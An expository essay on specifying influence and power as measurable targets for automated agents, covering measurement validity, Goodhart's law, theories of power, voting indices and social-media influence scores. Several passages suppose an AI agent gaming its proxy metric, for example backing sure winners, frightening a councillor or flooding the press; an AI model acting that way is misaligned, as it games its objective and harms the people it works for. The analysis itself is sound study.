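# Specifying Social Concepts Such as Influence and Power as Measurable Objectives for Automated Systems

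## How a social concept becomes a number to maximise

A social concept, such as power, influence, trust or polarisation, describes relations among people that nobody can observe directly. People infer that somebody has influence from things they can see, such as a vote, a meeting or a newspaper article. Many social concepts are also contested concepts, meaning that competent speakers disagree about what the word properly means, partly because they hold different values. People can nonetheless give an automated system an aim in these terms. The owner of a social network may want its feed to promote meaningful interaction, and the user of an AI assistant may ask it to increase their influence.

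A system cannot pursue an aim such as influence or power until it can tell which of two actions serves that aim better. Either a person supplies a stand-in that the system can compute, usually a number, or the system devises one. The system's actions then depend on the stand-in, which may differ a good deal from what the person had in mind.

Suppose a housing charity tells an AI agent (a language model that can search the web, send emails and carry out long tasks with little supervision) to "increase our influence on city housing policy". The agent has the charity's mailing list, press contacts and research archive, and its plan for the week will depend on what it counts as influence.

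| What the agent counts | Work that raises the count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Press mentions | Press releases, quotable attacks on the mayor | Journalists cover the quarrel and councillors ignore it |
| Followers on social media | Short videos on whatever is popular that week | Most of the new followers live in other cities |
| Meetings with officials | Requests for many short meetings with junior staff | Officials listen politely and keep to their plan |
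| Council votes changed | Briefings for the few undecided councillors | The agent credits the charity with a vote that a tenants' union won |

These kinds of work compete for the same staff hours, and some undo each other. The charity might get a week of coverage by attacking the mayor but lose its next meeting as a result. The agent also can't look up the right number in the research literature, because Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, counts tens of definitions of interest-group influence and as many methods of measuring it.

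### Four levels between the word and the number

Social scientists have a four-level scheme for tracking the choices involved: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) developed it for political science, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to the evaluation of generative AI.

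The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. For the charity, "influence" might mean that councillors have heard of it, that officials consult it before drafting a rule, that its proposals pass, that bad proposals fail early, or that people in the city think about renters differently than they did ten years ago.

Somebody has to choose from this range of meanings and write a systematised concept, which is an explicit definition fixed before anybody measures anything. The charity might settle on this one: "We have influence over a council decision to the extent that it comes out closer to our published position than it would have without our work." Wallach and colleagues also want the definition to connect the concept to things that people can observe, name the variables that capture those things, and state how the variables combine. So the charity adds that,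 for every council decision on housing, it will count the councillors who voted its way and would otherwise have voted against it, then add up the counts over a year. Adcock and Collier point out that established usage rules out some definitions (nobody would accept "leaflets printed" as a definition of influence), but they also warn against claiming that the background concept permits only one's own definition.

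The measurement instrument, or operational definition, is the procedure that produces the number. The charity could hire two former council clerks to read the minutes, the emails and its own contact log for each vote, and to mark every councillor as changed or unchanged according to a written guide with examples. It would have to choose between former clerks, who know the council's habits, and volunteers, who would cost less but need more training. It would also have to decide what to do when the two readers disagree.

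The measurements come last. Suppose the clerks find three changed votes on a longer notice period for evictions, none on a rent register and one on parking at a new estate, for a total of four that year. A trustee may reasonably object that the parking vote should not count as much as a vote on evictions. The clerks made no mistake, because the equal weighting comes from the rule, set two levels earlier, that the counts are added together.

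Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to a measuring instrument, skipping the second level, where the concept is defined precisely. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both relied on crowdworkers who were given only a broad definition and so used their own ideas about, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. An engineer who measures influence by counting press mentions, without first defining influence, skips the same step.

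### Disputes about the concept and disputes about the instrument

Before 2000, when a single party had long governed Mexico, a researcher might have given the country 5 out of 10 on an index of democracy. Adcock and Collier use this case to separate two complaints that sound alike. A critic may mean that the index fails to capture the definition of democracy behind it, or that the definition itself is poor. Evidence about Mexico can settle the first complaint, but the second needs an argument about what democracy is.

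The charity's trustees could disagree about whether the count is accurate or about whether votes are the right thing to count. One trustee might say that the clerks missed two councillors who changed their minds after visiting a damp tower block, and the clerks can check the emails. Another might object to counting votes because the charity's best work of the year was keeping a demolition plan off the agenda, so no vote took place. The clerks can't settle her objection by checking the emails, because theorists of power disagree about whether keeping an issue off the agenda is central to the concept.

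Disputes about what a concept means often look like disputes about how well it is measured. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of COMPAS, a scoring system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score went with the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Later papers proved that no such system can satisfy both standards when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. The two sides argued about error rates, but they disagreed about what fairness requires, and Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematics hid this choice from the people with most at stake. Writing down a definition of influence lets tenants dispute it, which very few of them could do if it existed only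 in a classifier.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measure reflects the intended concept. This evidence can be of several kinds, and five of the tests that Jacobs and Wallach describe matter most for the charity.

A measure has face validity if its results look plausible to people who know the case. If the charity's best score came in a month when its office was closed, a councillor would have reason to doubt the method. Some real measures fail this test. Many American school districts rate teachers by "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One such model gave a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

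Content validity requires that a measure cover everything in the definition and nothing else. The clerks' count lacks it if the charity's definition of influence covers all council decisions but the clerks read only the recorded votes. Adcock and Collier cite the sociologist Pamela Paxton's finding that several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy but used indicators that measured only male suffrage.

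Convergent validity requires agreement with other sound measures of the same concept, so the clerks' count should roughly follow what councillors report about who persuaded them. This test is hard to pass for influence. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three broad approaches: tracing how a decision came about, asking people which groups had influence, and checking how far each group got what it wanted (its "preference attainment"). Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, compared measures of this kind in a study of Swiss energy policy, with survey answers from 312 organisations. Each organisation rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed the organisations it considered influential. The researchers then counted how often others named each one. For preference attainment, they compared the organisations' written positions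 on 44 items in two energy and climate bills with what parliament finally decided.

The self-ratings and the reputations showed some common trend, but preference attainment seemed to measure something else. Organisations with larger political budgets scored higher on self-rated influence and reputation, but lower on preference attainment. These associations do not show that larger budgets reduce preference attainment. But an agent using such data to decide whether the charity should spend more on lobbying would reach opposite conclusions depending on the measure it used, even though researchers publish all three as measures of influence.

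Oeri and colleagues also explain why no measure of influence is clearly the best. Organisations assessing their own influence may exaggerate it, or play it down to avoid a backlash. Reputational measures favour groups that campaign in public over those that lobby ministers privately. Preference attainment can also mislead, because a group may get everything it wanted through a stronger ally's efforts, or lose a vote after preventing something worse. Results also depend on how preference attainment is measured. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, the situation that would prevail if no new policy passed.

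Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of risk scores that all count arrests as crimes.

Discriminant validity requires that a measure not follow a different concept too closely. If the clerks' count rises equally for every tenants' group in the city after an election, it probably reflects the new council's sympathies. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the measure. If the trustees close the charity's advice desk because advice changes no votes, that loss counts against the measure. A measure used in American health care, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss at length, lacked both kinds of validity. Programmes that offer extra care to the neediest patients selected them by predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one model and found that only 18% of the patients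 it selected were Black. Black and white patients with comparable needs had incurred very different costs because they had different access to care. The score therefore partly measured access, and using it directed help away from people who had lacked it.

Some theorists reject the starting point of this approach. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This condition is simpler, but influence may not meet it. The charity's standing with journalists and its standing with councillors may rise and fall separately, in which case there may be no single attribute that causes the number to vary.

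Researchers also disagree about what validation should cover. Adcock and Collier limit it to the link between the scores and the systematised concept, excluding disputes about the definition. Wallach and colleagues apply the same tests to the definition too. The broader approach seems safer for a number that an automated system will act on, because an accurate measure of a bad definition can do as much damage as a bad measure.

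### A measure to describe and a measure to aim at

So far the charity has only taken measurements. A measure becomes a target when someone builds, trains or tells a system to increase or decrease it, and this changes what the charity needs to know about the measure.

If a charity's press mentions rose and fell with its influence for ten years because the same careful research impressed both reporters and councillors, press mentions would be a tolerable measure of influence for an annual report. But an automated agent told to maximise press mentions can drop the research and send out fifty press releases a month. The old correlation depended on the research, so the trustees could then infer little about the charity's influence from its press mentions. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law.

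People also game measures that become targets. Jacobs and Wallach describe how schools manipulated their value-added scores and teachers taught to the test after school districts began using the scores to decide on resources and teachers' jobs. Wallach and colleagues advise retesting a measure whenever it is used in a new context, and turning a descriptive measure into a target surely counts as a new context.

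### Three routes into a system, and two gaps

A definition can enter a system by three routes. On the most explicit one, a programmer writes a formula. The clerks' count, with a weight for importance, would be

I = Σ w_d × c_d,

where c_d is the number of councillors whose votes the charity changed on decision d, w_d is the weight of that decision, and the sum runs over the year's decisions. With equal weights, an agent that finds parking votes easier to win than eviction votes will work on parking. With a weight of 5 for evictions and 1 for parking, it would give up four parking votes to win one on evictions. Anybody who reads the formula can see this and object.

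Another method is to use a judge, usually a language model, to score text or behaviour for the concept. The charity could give the model a log of the week's work and prompt it to rate the gain in influence from 1 to 10. Or staff could mark several hundred logs themselves and train a model to predict their marks. Either way, part of the definition now depends on what the model has learned about the word, which nobody can inspect directly. Much the same was true of the crowdworkers, who worked from a broad definition of a stereotype.

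On the remaining route, nobody supplies a measure. A staff member types the instruction, and the agent interprets it. The agent may choose to maximise followers only because its tools display the follower count, and may choose something else the next time. An agent can also combine routes, for example by interpreting an instruction and then writing a formula to track its progress.

Errors can enter at two points along these routes. First, the measure may depart from the designer's definition, as when the designer meant votes that the charity changed and the clerks credit it with votes that the tenants' union won. Coding the votes more accurately would narrow that gap. Second, the designer's definition may differ from what the user meant. If the charity's director wanted officials to consult her before they draft a rule, the agent would pursue the wrong goal even with a flawless count of changed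 votes, and somebody would have to ask her what she meant to correct it. When the agent interprets the instruction itself, its reading replaces the designer's definition, and the director can compare that reading with what she meant only if the agent has put it into words.

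## What "power" and "influence" can mean

One of the charity's trustees wanted credit for a demolition plan that never came to a vote. Political scientists in the United States argued about cases like hers in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were trying to determine who has power in a city. Their answers depended on how they defined power. A designer who writes a measure of power or influence today has to choose among much the same definitions.

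### Getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't

In 1957 the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, started from two people who give orders to traffic. A man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. A policeman at a crossing where most cars go straight on orders them to turn, and they do. Only the policeman has power, because the drivers would have kept to the right anyway. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the extent as a difference between two probabilities:

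M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B does x if A performs a certain act, and p₂ is the probability that B does x if A does not.

Suppose a student, Jones, has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves it at 0.01, so M, the change in probability, is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 0.99, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, as with a son who would have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

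Each value of M applies to only one kind of act and one kind of response. If a president's television appeal raises from 0.1 to 0.4 the probability that the Senate votes for a tax increase, his power over that vote by that means is 0.3, but this figure doesn't measure his power over foreign policy. Dahl could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say whether he or the police had more power, because no valid scale combines the number of people who respond, what they do and how far the probability moves. An agent meant to maximise the charity's power needs such a scale, and someone has to invent it, as the trustees did when they weighted evictions against parking.

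Estimating M is harder than defining it, because nobody records what would have happened otherwise. Dahl's attempt to rank senators shows how researchers work around this. Suppose the Senate passes a bill with probability p₁ if a given senator works for it, p₂ if he works against it and p₃ if he does nothing. His power is p₁ − p₃ when he works for bills and p₃ − p₂ when he works against them. The sum of the two is p₁ − p₂, which can be estimated without p₃. This helps because roll-call records show only votes for and against. Dahl and two colleagues used a similar measure to rank 34 senators on their votes from 1946 to 1954, treating each vote as a sign of what the senator had worked for beforehand.

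A senator who never tries to sway a vote, and simply votes for whatever he expects to win, can still score 1, the maximum. If he guesses perfectly, the bills he votes for always pass and the bills he votes against always fail. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and said that in such a case the Senate has power over the senator. Observing what senators do before the vote would solve the problem, but he doubted that anybody would have such observations for many decisions. An automated agent with this score as its target could do very well by backing sure winners, which takes much less effort than persuading anyone. Influence rewards in machine learning, which an agent receives for changing what other agents do, depend on the same comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

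### Issues that never come to a vote

When Dahl later studied New Haven, he used something simpler than M. Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power* that Dahl took a few key issues (urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations) and looked at who prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, and Dahl and his followers concluded that no single elite ran the city.

This method equates having power with using it. Dahl was arguing against the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had written that being in a position to make large decisions matters more than making them. M is closer to Mills's view than the New Haven study is, since under M Dahl has a power of 0.98 over Jones's reading even if he never makes the threat. Likewise, a landlords' association with a large campaign fund may have a great deal of power over councillors without spending any of the money, and counting victories would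 miss that power.

The method also misses whatever never becomes an issue. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines "nondecision-making" as limiting actual decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In its example, drawn from a study of a small town called Springdale, school administrators had grievances but kept quiet because they knew the town's rural values, its habit of settling everything unanimously and the scarcity of professional people among its leaders. Nobody had decided anything against them, and a researcher reviewing the town's decisions would have found no conflict over the schools.

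Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions", which Bachrach and Baratz take up, explains why a record of compliance is poor evidence of power. A may get B's agreement every time only because A never asks for anything B would refuse. A president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes will see them all pass, but that doesn't mean he has power over Congress. In Springdale, it was the weaker side that adjusted, giving in before the stronger side had done anything.

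Dahl's formula, applied in the obvious way, gives a misleading result for Springdale. Suppose tenants are certain that their landlord evicts people who complain. They stay silent whether or not he threatens them, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and M is 0, the same as for a landlord whom nobody fears. To get a sensible figure, the researcher has to compare their silence with what they would do if he were unable to evict them. The formula does not specify which comparison to make, and M can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 depending on the choice.

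Some critics doubted that this called for a new concept. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that "nondecision" had never become a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could handle everything the concept was meant to cover. He also objected that it confuses covert control with a general bias in the system. He has a point about the formula at least, because x need not be a vote. It could be "the tenants' petition reaches the agenda", and then M measures agenda control as well as it measures anything else. But somebody has to think of that x first, and a system that takes its list of issues from the council's minutes will miss any issue that was kept out of them.

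Bachrach and Baratz also separated power from influence, two words that Dahl used interchangeably. On their account, A has power over B when the two want different things and B complies for fear of something A threatens. A has influence when B acts differently without any threat. If B complies because B considers the demand reasonable, A has authority, and if B complies without noticing the demand, A has manipulated B. If A gets the result without B's compliance, A has used force.

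So the same behaviour can fall under different headings. Suppose a man in uniform halts when a sentry shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" If he halts for fear of the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have halted for an unarmed one, so the gun was not his reason. Bachrach and Baratz admit that mixed motives make the line between power and influence hard to draw. For example, a young man who unhappily obeys his rich uncle may admire wealth or may want the inheritance, and perhaps can't say which. They think a close observer can usually infer reasons from behaviour, as courts infer intent, but they concede that their scheme is less workable than Dahl's.

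The distinction matters a good deal when a machine does the maximising. A councillor who changes her vote after meeting the charity may have found its briefing convincing, or she may have feared what it would tell its mailing list before the next election. In both cases the clerks would count one changed vote and M would be the same. An agent maximising either number would therefore score the same whether it persuaded her or frightened her.

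### Shaping what people want

Under pressure from Dahl's side, Bachrach and Baratz later conceded that a researcher who can find no conflict, open or hidden, has to assume that people really agree. Lukes questioned this, because somebody may have used power to secure that agreement and so kept the conflict from arising. He proposed a third dimension of power, beyond winning decisions and controlling the agenda, and argued that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his generic definition, under which A has used power over B if what A does to B goes against B's interests.

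Lukes's third dimension of power is the hardest of these definitions to measure. Suppose the tenants of a damp building never complain. They may complain in ways the landlord doesn't notice, get something in return such as low rent, or think they have too much to lose by protesting. They may also have come to believe that flats are simply damp. Lukes discusses a longer list of explanations from the sociologist Charles Tilly, and agrees with him that several can hold at once. Of the four given here, only the belief that damp is normal clearly fits the third dimension, and then only if somebody's influence produced it. A survey won't identify such cases, because tenants who have got used to damp give the same answers as tenants who don't mind it.

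To tell them apart, an observer needs a view of the tenants' interests that does not depend on what the tenants now say they want. Many people object to this, with some reason, since a system that computes people's "real" interests could attribute any disagreement with its conclusions to somebody's power over them. But a system that takes stated preferences at face value will not detect the influence of whoever shapes those preferences.

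### Power to and power over

These definitions all describe "power over", the ability to make other people act or think differently. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone resists. For example, tenants who pool their savings and hire a roofer gain the power to keep their flats dry, and nobody needs to lose power for them to gain it.

Political theorists treat this partly as a question of whether power is zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain must be another's loss. James Read argues that the zero-sum view cannot explain relations that mix conflict with cooperation, including democratic competition under agreed rules. He considers the theories of Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt the most elaborate alternatives, though flawed. Lukes's generic definition requires harm to someone's interests, so it excludes "power to", such as tenants' power to mend their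 own roof.

Technical measures of an agent's power mostly measure what the agent is able to do. Empowerment, for instance, rises with the range of states that an agent's actions can reliably bring about. One difficulty with these measures is that abilities can't always be ranked from less to more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

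Getting what one wants is not enough for power of either sort. The political scientist Keith Dowding, whose approach *power and luck* (2012) criticises, insists that luck is not power. A tenants' group that wants a rent register is merely lucky if its councillors favoured one all along. Preference attainment compares a group's position with the final decision, so it gives lucky groups the same score as powerful ones.

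### Fifty votes, forty-nine and one

Power seems easiest to measure in committees with fixed votes, since the rules are public and the arithmetic is exact. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) uses a three-member body in which A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass.

The Banzhaf index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, counts how often a member's departure would turn a winning group into a losing one. Three groups can win: A with B (99 votes), A with C (51), and all three (100). B and C together have only 50. In each winning pair, either member's departure loses the vote. When all three vote together, only A's departure does, because A needs just one of the others to win. So A is critical three times, B once and C once, which gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the total.

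The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik counted the orders in which members can join a motion one at a time, instead of counting groups. The pivot in each order is the member who brings the total to 51 or more. A member's power is the number of orders in which they are the pivot, divided by the number of possible orders, here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivot |
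|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A gets 4/6, and B and C get 1/6 each. The two indices give A different values, but both give B, with 49 votes, exactly as much power as C, with one. B's 48 extra votes never change the outcome, because B can't win without A, and A can win with C instead.

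Riker's own variant credits members for being in the winning group rather than for completing it. If everyone who has joined by the time the total reaches 51 gets a credit, A has six, B four and C four, or shares of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. A therefore holds 43, 60 or 67 per cent of the power in the same committee, depending on which plausible rule is used.

All these figures follow from the votes and the threshold alone. Riker notes that the Shapley-Shubik index covers only the power that comes from the right to vote, where nothing but voting determines the outcome. If A and C promise to vote together on everything, their 51 votes decide every outcome and B's votes no longer matter. If B and C make the pact instead, A needs both of them, whereas before it needed only one and could play them off against each other. Counted as a single member, the pact between B and C has half the power on either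 index, while separately they had a combined 40 per cent on Banzhaf's and a third on Shapley and Shubik's. But the official votes and the threshold have not changed, so a system that reads only the committee's rules will still report 60, 20, 20 and 4/6, 1/6, 1/6.

The indices fail more seriously when one member controls the agenda. Suppose A and B both prefer a rent register to a longer notice period for evictions, and prefer either to no change. C prefers the longer notice period to no change, and no change to a rent register. If anyone can propose motions, A and B pass the register by 99 votes to 1. But if C is the chair and alone decides which motions come to a vote, C can put forward only the longer notice period, which passes by 100 votes to none because all three prefer it to no change. C has chosen the outcome with a single vote, yet both indices still rank C level with B. A researcher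 who counts winners and losers would find no power at work, because the minutes record a unanimous decision.

Riker compared the Shapley-Shubik index with four other formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, and found at least four distinct meanings among them. When three people have equal chances to affect an outcome and no chance to affect each other, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each of them a third of the power, but under Dahl's definition none of them has power over another. The Shapley-Shubik shares always add up to one, so power can shift between members but the total can't change. A system told to raise everybody's power, as measured by this index, could therefore never succeed.

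### Whether a definition can be neutral

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some concepts researchers will never settle on the right definition, however careful they are. Two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils can settle the matter by inspecting the paint more closely, because they normally agree on what "painted in oils" means. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may have no such agreement about what "work of art" means. On Gallie's account, such a concept expresses a value judgement and has several parts, which its users weigh differently. Each side knows that the other disputes its usage, and both trace the concept back to a shared model case.

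In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) applies this to professionalism in medicine. One camp puts the doctor's autonomy first, another puts accountability to society first, and both trace their view to the physician William Osler. Bowker argues that ranking such goods is a moral judgement, so the camps can disagree without either having made a factual mistake.

Lukes claims that power is essentially contested because anyone who applies the word has to decide what counts as a person's interests. Dahl's New Haven study took interests to be the preferences that people openly pursue in politics. Bachrach and Baratz added grievances that never get a hearing, and Lukes also includes interests that people may not recognise. Choosing among these definitions is partly a choice of values.

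The claim is open to doubt. Lukes presents his generic definition as common ground beneath the rival views, but Arendt and Parsons would reject it because it excludes "power to". Perhaps "power" is one word for several different things. In the dialogue that closes Dahl's article, a strict "operationalist" proposes dropping the word and speaking of Power 1, Power 2 and so on. That would settle some disputes, including most of those between people who mean "power to" and people who mean "power over". It would not settle the case of the tenants who have got used to the damp. Lukes and Dahl could agree on every label and still disagree about whether somebody has wronged those tenants, and presumably people wanted to measure power in order to answer questions like that.

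The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more practical reply. He proposed explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one for a particular purpose. The new concept need not capture everything people mean, and is judged by how well it serves that purpose. Philosophers who now work on "conceptual engineering" go further and ask which concepts people ought to use. Critics object that a new definition changes the subject, but some conceptual engineers answer that the subject stays the same as long as the new concept serves the same function as the old one. Dahl's approach was similar to Carnap's. He held that researchers must decide for each study which people and which responses to treat as comparable, and the theorist in his dialogue defends M as a standard for seeing how an actual measure falls short.

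This reply seems good enough for the charity. The trustees want to know where to put their staff hours, and they can define influence as changed votes for that purpose. If the definition they chose serves them badly, they bear the consequences themselves and can drop it.

The case is different when someone stipulates a definition for other people. Suppose the council builds a system that gives more consultation time to groups with little influence, and defines influence as the proportion of a group's proposals that pass. A landlords' association that makes ten proposals and wins four scores 40 per cent. A tenants' group that makes one modest request, because it expects the council to reject anything bolder, and wins it scores 100 per cent, so it gets less time than the landlords. Even if the council states its definition and purpose openly, it has sided with one party in the dispute between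 Dahl and his critics, and the tenants, who lose by it, never accepted that purpose. Gallie worried that people who learn that a concept is essentially contested may stop trying to persuade their opponents and simply overrule them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between a concept and a particular conception of it, and the distinction also applies to instructions given to machines. A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly has certain examples in mind, but he expects them to apply the instruction to cases he never thought of, and he is open to hearing that one of his examples was wrong. He is appealing to the concept of fairness, not laying down his own conception of it. A charity director who types "increase our influence" may well mean it in the same way. A trustee can later convince her that the demolition plan should count, but an agent with a fixed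 formula for counting votes will keep using it until somebody rewrites it.

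## Influence measured in social networks

Dahl doubted that anyone would observe enough of what senators did before a vote to distinguish a senator who persuaded others from one who took the position he expected to win. Online social networks seemed to remove that obstacle. By 2009, Twitter (now X) had records for about 55 million accounts of who followed whom, who passed on whose messages and who replied. Engineers have used such records to score every user's influence and to pick the few people a campaign should approach to spread its message furthest. Both tasks require knowing how one person's actions changed another's behaviour, but the records show only that one person acted and another then did something.

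### Followers, reposts and mentions

The most obvious measure of influence is the number of followers. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010) compared follower counts with counts of reposts (then called retweets), which pass a message on to the reposter's own followers, and mentions, which are posts written to or about a user by name. They crawled the site in August 2009 and kept the 6.2 million users who had posted at least ten times. They ranked these users by each count and calculated how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

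| Rankings compared | All 6.2 million users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and reposts | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
| Reposts and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

The agreement between the rankings by followers, reposts and mentions across all users is largely an artefact, because many users with very few followers also had no reposts or mentions and so tied near the bottom of every ranking. Among users with many followers, the follower count is a poor guide to how often others repost what they write. The three top-20 lists had only two names in common, the actor Ashton Kutcher and the rapper Puff Daddy. Cha and colleagues concluded that followers reflect a user's popularity, reposts the value of what the user writes, and mentions the value of the user's name.

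Small changes in the counting altered the results. When the researchers divided reposts and mentions by the number of tweets a user had written, local opinion leaders ranked first. Ranking users by how much they tweeted put robots first, and ranking them by how many accounts they followed put spammers first, so the researchers dropped both measures. They caught these problems by looking at the top-ranked names, which is a test of face validity.

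None of these counts allows for how thinly followers spread their attention. The computer scientist Daniel Tunkelang proposed a formula that does, known as TunkRank, which Gayo-Avello (2010), in *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms*, reviewed. It estimates how many people will read what a user X writes:

Influence(X) = Σ (1 + p × Influence(Y)) / F_Y,

where the sum runs over X's followers Y, F_Y is the number of accounts that Y follows, and p is the probability that Y reposts a message. A follower who follows 200 accounts, and whom nobody follows, adds 1/200 of a point to X's score. A follower who follows only X adds a whole point. By this formula, 1,000 bots that follow nobody else are worth as much as 200,000 such ordinary followers. Gayo-Avello thought it plausible that fake accounts could exploit TunkRank, as they exploit PageRank, Google's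 method of ranking web pages by the links they receive.

In *Influence and Passivity in Social Media*, Romero, Asur and colleagues (2010) examined 300 hours of tweets from September 2009 and found that the average user reposted only one in 318 of the links they received. They reasoned that it takes more influence to get a repost from somebody who rarely reposts than from somebody who often does. Their algorithm therefore gives every user an influence score and a passivity score, and calculates each from the other.

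Suppose the charity posts ten links, of which a councillor reposts two and a volunteer reposts eight. A landlords' association also posts ten, of which the councillor reposts one and the volunteer none. Every account starts with an influence of 1. The algorithm first shares out each poster's influence as passivity among the accounts linked to it, in proportion to the fraction of its posts each one ignored. The councillor ignored 0.8 of the charity's links and the volunteer 0.2, so they receive 0.8 and 0.2. The algorithm links two accounts only if one has reposted the other at least once, so the councillor is the only person linked to the landlords and receives their whole 1. Her passivity is now 1.8, and the volunteer's is 0.2.

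The algorithm then divides each person's passivity among the accounts they reposted, in proportion to the share of links they accepted from each. The charity receives 1.2 points for the councillor's two reposts, which is two-thirds of the councillor's 1.8, and all of the volunteer's 0.2 for eight reposts, for a total of 1.4. The landlords receive the councillor's remaining 0.6. The algorithm rescales the scores and repeats both steps until they settle, which took tens of rounds for a network of about 450,000 Twitter users.

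Romero and colleagues tested the scores against the number of clicks on 3.2 million shortened links. The average influence score of the users who posted a link predicted the upper limit on its clicks. Links from users with very low scores almost never got more than 100 clicks, while the limit for users with very high scores was about 100,000. Follower counts and past reposts predicted this limit much less well. No measure predicted the exact number of clicks, partly because people also find links outside Twitter. Clicks were not used to calculate the scores, so the scores' success in predicting the limit is good evidence of convergent validity, at least for influence over what people click on.

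Some of the highest-scoring accounts with few followers were running contests in which anyone who reposted their links might win a prize. One contest account ranked 153,286th by followers and 13th by influence. It probably got people to repost things they would otherwise have ignored, which is what Dahl's definition requires, but a charity that wants to change housing policy would learn little from it.

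### How Klout scored 750 million people

Klout was a company that rated a person's influence with a single number between 0 and 100. It published scores from 2008 until its last owner, Lithium Technologies, closed it in 2018. *The Rise of Social Botnets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) mentions that Chevrolet offered three-day test drives in 2011 to selected people with a score of at least 35, and that the customer-service firm Genesys gave priority to complaints from people with high scores. Some employers also looked at applicants' scores, according to the Scientific American blog post *Klout Is Important Even If You Aren't Using It*.

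In *Klout Score*, Klout engineers Rao, Spasojevic and colleagues (2015) call influence "a broad and subjective concept" and define a user's influence as the ability to induce reactions in other users. To measure it, their system processed 45 billion interactions a day from nine networks, including Twitter, Facebook, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and calculated scores for 750 million users from more than 3,600 features.

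About 3,550 of these features counted reactions over the previous 90 days, broken down by who reacted, when, on which network, to what and in what way. One feature, for example, counted the comments a user's peers had left on the user's Facebook photos in the past week. About 60 others changed slowly, such as job titles, follower counts and the number of links to a person's Wikipedia page.

The engineers needed a weight for every feature, and got the weights from human judgements. Evaluators saw pairs of users whom they knew on a network and chose the more influential of the two. Klout collected close to a million of these choices, kept only the pairs that one user had won by at least two votes, and fitted weights to match. A user's score on one network was then

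s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f is a feature, on a logarithmic scale and relative to the highest value anybody had, and each w is its weight. Rao and colleagues mention no definition of influence for the evaluators to apply. Like the crowdworkers who judged stereotypes for StereoSet, they presumably used their own.

The fitting method allowed no negative weights because the engineers had designed every feature so that a higher value meant more influence. A hundred comments calling someone a liar could therefore raise that person's score but never lower it. On most networks, the fitted models had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.70 to 0.75. The engineers considered this fairly high, given that the evaluators sometimes disagreed.

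Klout had no human judgements about how to combine the networks, so the engineers chose those weights by rules of thumb, such as the size of each network. They combined the scores in the way one calculates the long side of a right-angled triangle:

raw score = √((v₁s₁)² + (v₂s₂)² + …),

where v is the weight of a network. With weights of 1, somebody with 0.4 on Twitter alone would get 0.4, and linking a Facebook account worth 0.3 would raise this to 0.5. A fuller record may justify a higher score, but two equally influential people could end up with different scores because one of them had linked more accounts.

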